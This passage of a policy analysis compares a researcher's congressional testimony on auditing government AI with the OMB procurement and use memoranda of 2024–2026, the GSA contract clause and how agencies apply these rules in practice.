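Ghani did not tell the senators who should carry out the audits, how often, or what should follow a bad result. His other work addresses some of this. The Aequitas paper recommends that developers audit their models while building them, and that policymakers audit a model before accepting it and periodically afterwards. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Answers*, an interview from the week of the hearing, Ghani said that the people a system affects should help to evaluate it. Neither source sets an interval. A fixed interval alone may not suit AI, because a vendor might replace a model within weeks, as Raj told the senators. Auditing after every major update, as well as on a regular schedule, would make more sense.

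Staffing is another problem. GAO had told the same committee in May 2023, in *Key Practices to Help Ensure Accountability in Federal Use of AI*, that third-party audits were important and that agencies needed enough expert staff to speed up their adoption of AI. In GAO's 2026 work on AI procurement, officials still listed early testing and continuous evaluation among their main challenges. Outside auditors can help if they have access to the data. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a Dutch student-grant algorithm in which external auditors with such access found discrimination, and the people affected obtained recourse.

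An audit with no consequences may achieve little. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Wright and colleagues, whose 2024 research Galdón-Clavell cites, found that only 5 percent of 391 employers had posted one. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes accountability as a chain from information to independent evaluation to consequences such as liability and regulation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Toward AI Accountability* also calls for new enforcement mechanisms. Ghani's answer at the hearing covers evaluation but not consequences, although his proposal that systems should "expire" unless renewed suggests one possible penalty.

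The right consequence depends on who is responsible for the failure. In the job-training example, a contract could require the vendor to close the gap between 70 and 40 percent at its own expense, and let the office end the contract if it didn't. It would be unfair to penalize the vendor for the counselors' decisions, or for a goal that the office chose badly. The agency is responsible for those failures, and correcting them would take someone with authority over it, such as an inspector general or Congress.

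## How much of this appears in OMB's procurement guidance?

Two administrations have issued guidance that covers much of what Ghani wanted on testing, monitoring and vendor lock-in. Neither told agencies to check whether they had chosen the right goals, and a requirement to consult affected communities was in force for only four months.

### The 2024 memoranda

Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, signed two memoranda on AI in 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, governed how agencies use AI. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-18, governed how they buy it.

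The strictest rules in M-24-10 covered rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt minimum practices for such AI or stop using it, although they could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. Before using the AI, an agency had to write an assessment of the AI's purpose, expected benefit and risks. It also had to test the AI in realistic conditions and have the results reviewed by officials who had not helped develop it. Once the AI was in use, the agency had to monitor it continually, review it at least once a year and train the staff who acted on its output.

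Agencies also had to check whether rights-impacting AI performed much worse for some demographic groups, reduce harmful disparities, and stop using the AI for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. They had to consult affected communities, tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, offer human review. The notice and human review requirements are close to the combination of disclosure and recourse that Ghani had described to Blumenthal.

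These rules still allowed the mistake in the job-training example. M-24-10 listed accuracy, precision and reliability as examples of what to compare across groups. An office that compared only precision (the share of picks that are correct) would have concluded that the system worked slightly better for group B, even though it missed most of the people in that group who needed help.

M-24-18 extended the same rules to contracts. Agencies had to identify their contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI by November 1, 2024 and make them comply by December 1. They had to get enough information from vendors to monitor the AI, and to consider asking how well it performed for particular groups in real-world use, which relates to Ghani's question about whom a system fails. Contracts had to give agencies the access and time to test the AI. When agencies ran independent evaluations, they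 had to use their own data, which the vendor should not have seen if that was practical.

To prevent lock-in, OMB required contracts for any kind of AI to provide for portable data, training for agency staff and transparent prices, wherever relevant and practicable. It also encouraged agencies to use short-term contracts so that they would regularly reassess what they were buying.

OMB partly anticipated the problem of a caseworker who starts using a general chatbot to assess claims. If an agency bought AI for a harmless purpose and later used it in a way that affected people's rights, M-24-18 required the agency to update the contract. The safeguards therefore depended on how the agency used the AI, but someone still had to notice when that use changed.

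Much of M-24-18 applied only briefly. Its rules for other AI contracts covered solicitations issued from March 23, 2025, and OMB withdrew the memorandum eleven days later.

### What changed in April 2025

The new OMB director, Russell Vought, replaced both memoranda on April 3, 2025. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), covers the use of AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers purchasing. In a White House (2025) statement, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

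Even so, Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasized how much of the earlier guidance survived, and that seems right for testing and contract terms. M-25-21 merged the two risk categories into one, high-impact AI, but kept the criterion of whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a significant decision. Agencies must still test high-impact AI before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the AI and offer a chance to appeal where appropriate.

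In a few places, the new guidance is closer to Ghani's proposals than the old guidance was. An impact assessment must now compare the AI's expected benefits with the agency's existing process, much as Ghani wanted. M-25-22 advises agencies to set criteria, where practicable, for "sunsetting" an AI system, which resembles Ghani's proposal that systems expire. It also requires agencies to test vendors' products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one, and recommends demonstrations in conditions close to real use. That would help with the problem Johnson and colleagues found in cities that had to sign a contract before they could try a system.

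OMB also strongly encourages performance-based contracts, in which the agency specifies the result it wants and measures the vendor against it. A police department could use one to judge a vendor by whether unjustified shootings fall, rather than by whether logins are reliable. In 2024, OMB told agencies that pay vendors for performance to check that their measures matched "desired business and societal outcomes", but M-25-22 changed this to "business and mission outcomes". The change may make no difference to an employment office, whose mission is to get people into work, but an agency whose mission is to detect fraud could now more easily overlook the harm to people its system wrongly accuses.

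The guidance on documentation is generally weaker. M-25-22 encourages agencies, where appropriate, to prioritize getting documents that explain how the AI works and let agencies track its performance. For high-impact AI, agencies must tell vendors what documentation they will need and should ask for enough to complete the impact assessment. Contracts still can't stop an agency from sharing test results internally, but the protection no longer covers sharing them externally.

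The largest losses were in equity and consultation. M-25-21 still tells agencies to plan for risks such as unlawful discrimination, and to note any information about legally protected groups in the data. It no longer requires them to measure whether the AI performs worse for some groups. Under the 2025 rules, the job-training office could follow every minimum practice and still not know how many people in group B its system misses.

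Agencies also no longer have to seek out affected communities. They must give users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate. OMB still recommends public hearings and usability tests, but it no longer suggests outreach to federal employees' unions. A feedback form will mostly reach people who know that the system exists. Appeals will also come mostly from those people, because the minimum practices no longer include telling people when AI contributed to a decision against them.

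M-25-21 added an exemption for pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies each one. The exemption is defensible because agencies learn from trials, and a full assessment beforehand would require evidence that only a trial can supply. But OMB set no maximum length, so an agency could use a pilot to make real decisions about people for a long time.

The changeover also left a gap, because M-25-22 replaced its predecessor at once but applied only to solicitations issued from September 30, 2025. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to implement the minimum practices for high-impact AI. GSA announced its first $1 chatbot deals in August 2025, before either date.

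Both administrations exempted AI that is part of a national security system. They also exempted the intelligence agencies from the purchasing rules and the minimum practices. Raj's airstrip detector was meant for intelligence analysts, so the rules probably would not have covered it.

### Ghani's demands compared with the guidance

In the table, "riskier uses" means rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI in the 2024 guidance, and high-impact AI in the 2025 guidance. Many of the requirements apply only where practicable.

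| Ghani's demand | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the uses before buying | Required for riskier uses | Required |
| State the system's goals | Required for riskier uses | Required for riskier uses |
| Settle the trade-offs between kinds of error | Absent | Absent |
| Get documentation from the vendor | Required for riskier uses | Recommended, more firmly for riskier uses |
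| Run a trial before deployment | Required for riskier uses | Required for riskier uses |
| Monitor the system in use | Required for riskier uses | Required |
| Values audit | Absent | Absent |
| Technical audit | Required for riskier uses | Required for riskier uses |
| Interaction audit | Recommended | Absent |
| Outcome audit | Required for riskier uses | Recommended |
| Involve affected communities | Required for rights-impacting AI | Recommended |
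| Train procurement staff | Recommended | Recommended |
| Make it easier to leave a vendor | Required | Required |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. Identifying uses falls short of the scoping Ghani wanted, because an agency can list uses for a chatbot without asking whether its problem needs one. On values, agencies had to weigh benefits against risks in 2024, but nobody had to ask whether the agencies had chosen the right benefit.

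Both sets of rules require training for staff who act on an AI system's output, but training is not an interaction audit. M-24-10 came closer by advising agencies to consider how the people using a system might cause it to fail. The 2024 entry for the outcome audit is also generous, because agencies had to detect changes in the AI's effect on rights and safety, and an employment office could do that without learning whether anyone had found a job.

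OMB also specified who should do the auditing, which Ghani had left open at the hearing. Under both sets of rules, the independent reviewer can be an official of the same agency who did not work on the system. This is cheaper than hiring outsiders, but an internal reviewer may hesitate to condemn a project that senior officials support. M-25-21 does add a requirement that whoever accepts the risk sign for it, so that an identifiable person is responsible if the system fails.

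### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". OMB put it into effect on December 11 with M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum sets two principles for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should be nonpartisan, and developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

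Every new solicitation for a language model must include terms on both principles. Agencies must ask vendors for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for more, such as results from tests for political bias. M-26-04 directs agencies to make the relevant terms a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

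This is the procedure Ghani recommended, applied to different values. The buyer states its values before the purchase, and the vendor supplies evidence that the product complies with them. This version also includes a penalty, which Ghani's answer on audits lacked. But the president, not each agency, chose the values, and they apply to almost every language model the government buys. OMB acknowledged in a footnote that neutrality will probably matter less than truthfulness in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

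A president has a reasonable claim to set values for federal purchases, because voters can remove a president and Ghani offered no other way to settle disagreements about values. The two principles are weak in that they cover what a model writes but not what happens to people afterwards. An agency could run a benefits program with a chatbot that answers every question truthfully and neutrally, and the program could still fail the people who most need help.

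Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is well founded, because an agency can meet the minimum by collecting documents that vendors write about their own products. The second is a little harsh, because agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

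### The rules in December 2026

Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, describes such memoranda as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures. Much can change when those procedures become contract clauses, as GSA's standard clause shows. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to an earlier draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final version mostly drops that term and the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments", Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Agencies remain bound by M-26-04, which still contains both principles.

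Parts of the clause would help with the monitoring Ghani wanted. A vendor must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model perform worse. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend use of a model at any time. However, if it ends a contract because the vendor is at fault, the vendor is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25 percent of the order's value. The agency would have to pay the rest, which could discourage it from ending the contract.

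In October 2026, the Pentagon's contracting policy office issued its own guidance, a memo to acquisition leaders on applying the truth-seeking and neutrality directives, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

As of December 2026, agencies buy AI under M-25-22, use it under M-25-21 and apply M-26-04 to language models. GSA also includes its clause in its own new contracts. M-26-04 lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and the section of the 2022 Act behind M-25-22 expires the same month. The clause lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation.

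In 2024, Peters tried to make the requirements more durable by introducing a procurement bill, the PREPARED for AI Act, but Congress did not pass it before the term ended in January 2025.

### Did the testimony influence OMB?

The similarities between Ghani's proposals and the 2024 memoranda are not evidence that his testimony influenced them. M-24-18 cites the 2022 Act and Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, as its basis, and does not mention Ghani. Congress had passed the Act nine months before the hearing. For further advice, the memorandum refers agencies to two documents that were already public when Ghani testified, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

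The timing allows for some influence. OMB published a draft of M-24-10 on November 1, 2023, seven weeks after the hearing, and revised it after public comments. However, officials could have found the case for testing, monitoring and documentation in many other places. An idea specific to Ghani would be better evidence of influence, but OMB's guidance doesn't include his most distinctive one, the sequence of four audits.

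### What agencies do with the rules

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and vendors can struggle to reconcile the AI guidance with ordinary procurement rules. One difficulty is knowing when in a purchase to assess risks and impacts. Ghani would have agencies do this before writing the request for proposals. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment only before deployment, by which time the agency may have signed a contract and lost its best chance to ask for something different.

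M-25-21 also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice for a specific system after a written risk assessment, if following the practice would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the Department of Homeland Security's October 2026 policy goes further by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's directive, including its bans on particular uses, and that experts were alarmed. The department's policy can't cancel OMB's conditions for waiving OMB's own rules, but it weakens any protections the department had added.

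An agency can avoid needing a waiver by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for hiring decisions. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, issued a memo on AI that helps staff evaluate applicants or check the process before a job offer. Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that, according to the memo, these uses probably don't belong in the category that needs more risk management.

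That may be correct if officials make up their own minds. But a tool meant only to "support" a decision can determine it if busy staff accept nearly every recommendation. To find out, an agency would have to compare the recommendations with the decisions, as Ghani's interaction audit would do. Without that comparison, an agency can classify a system as low-risk because it assumes that staff exercise judgment, and the classification then exempts the agency from checking that assumption.
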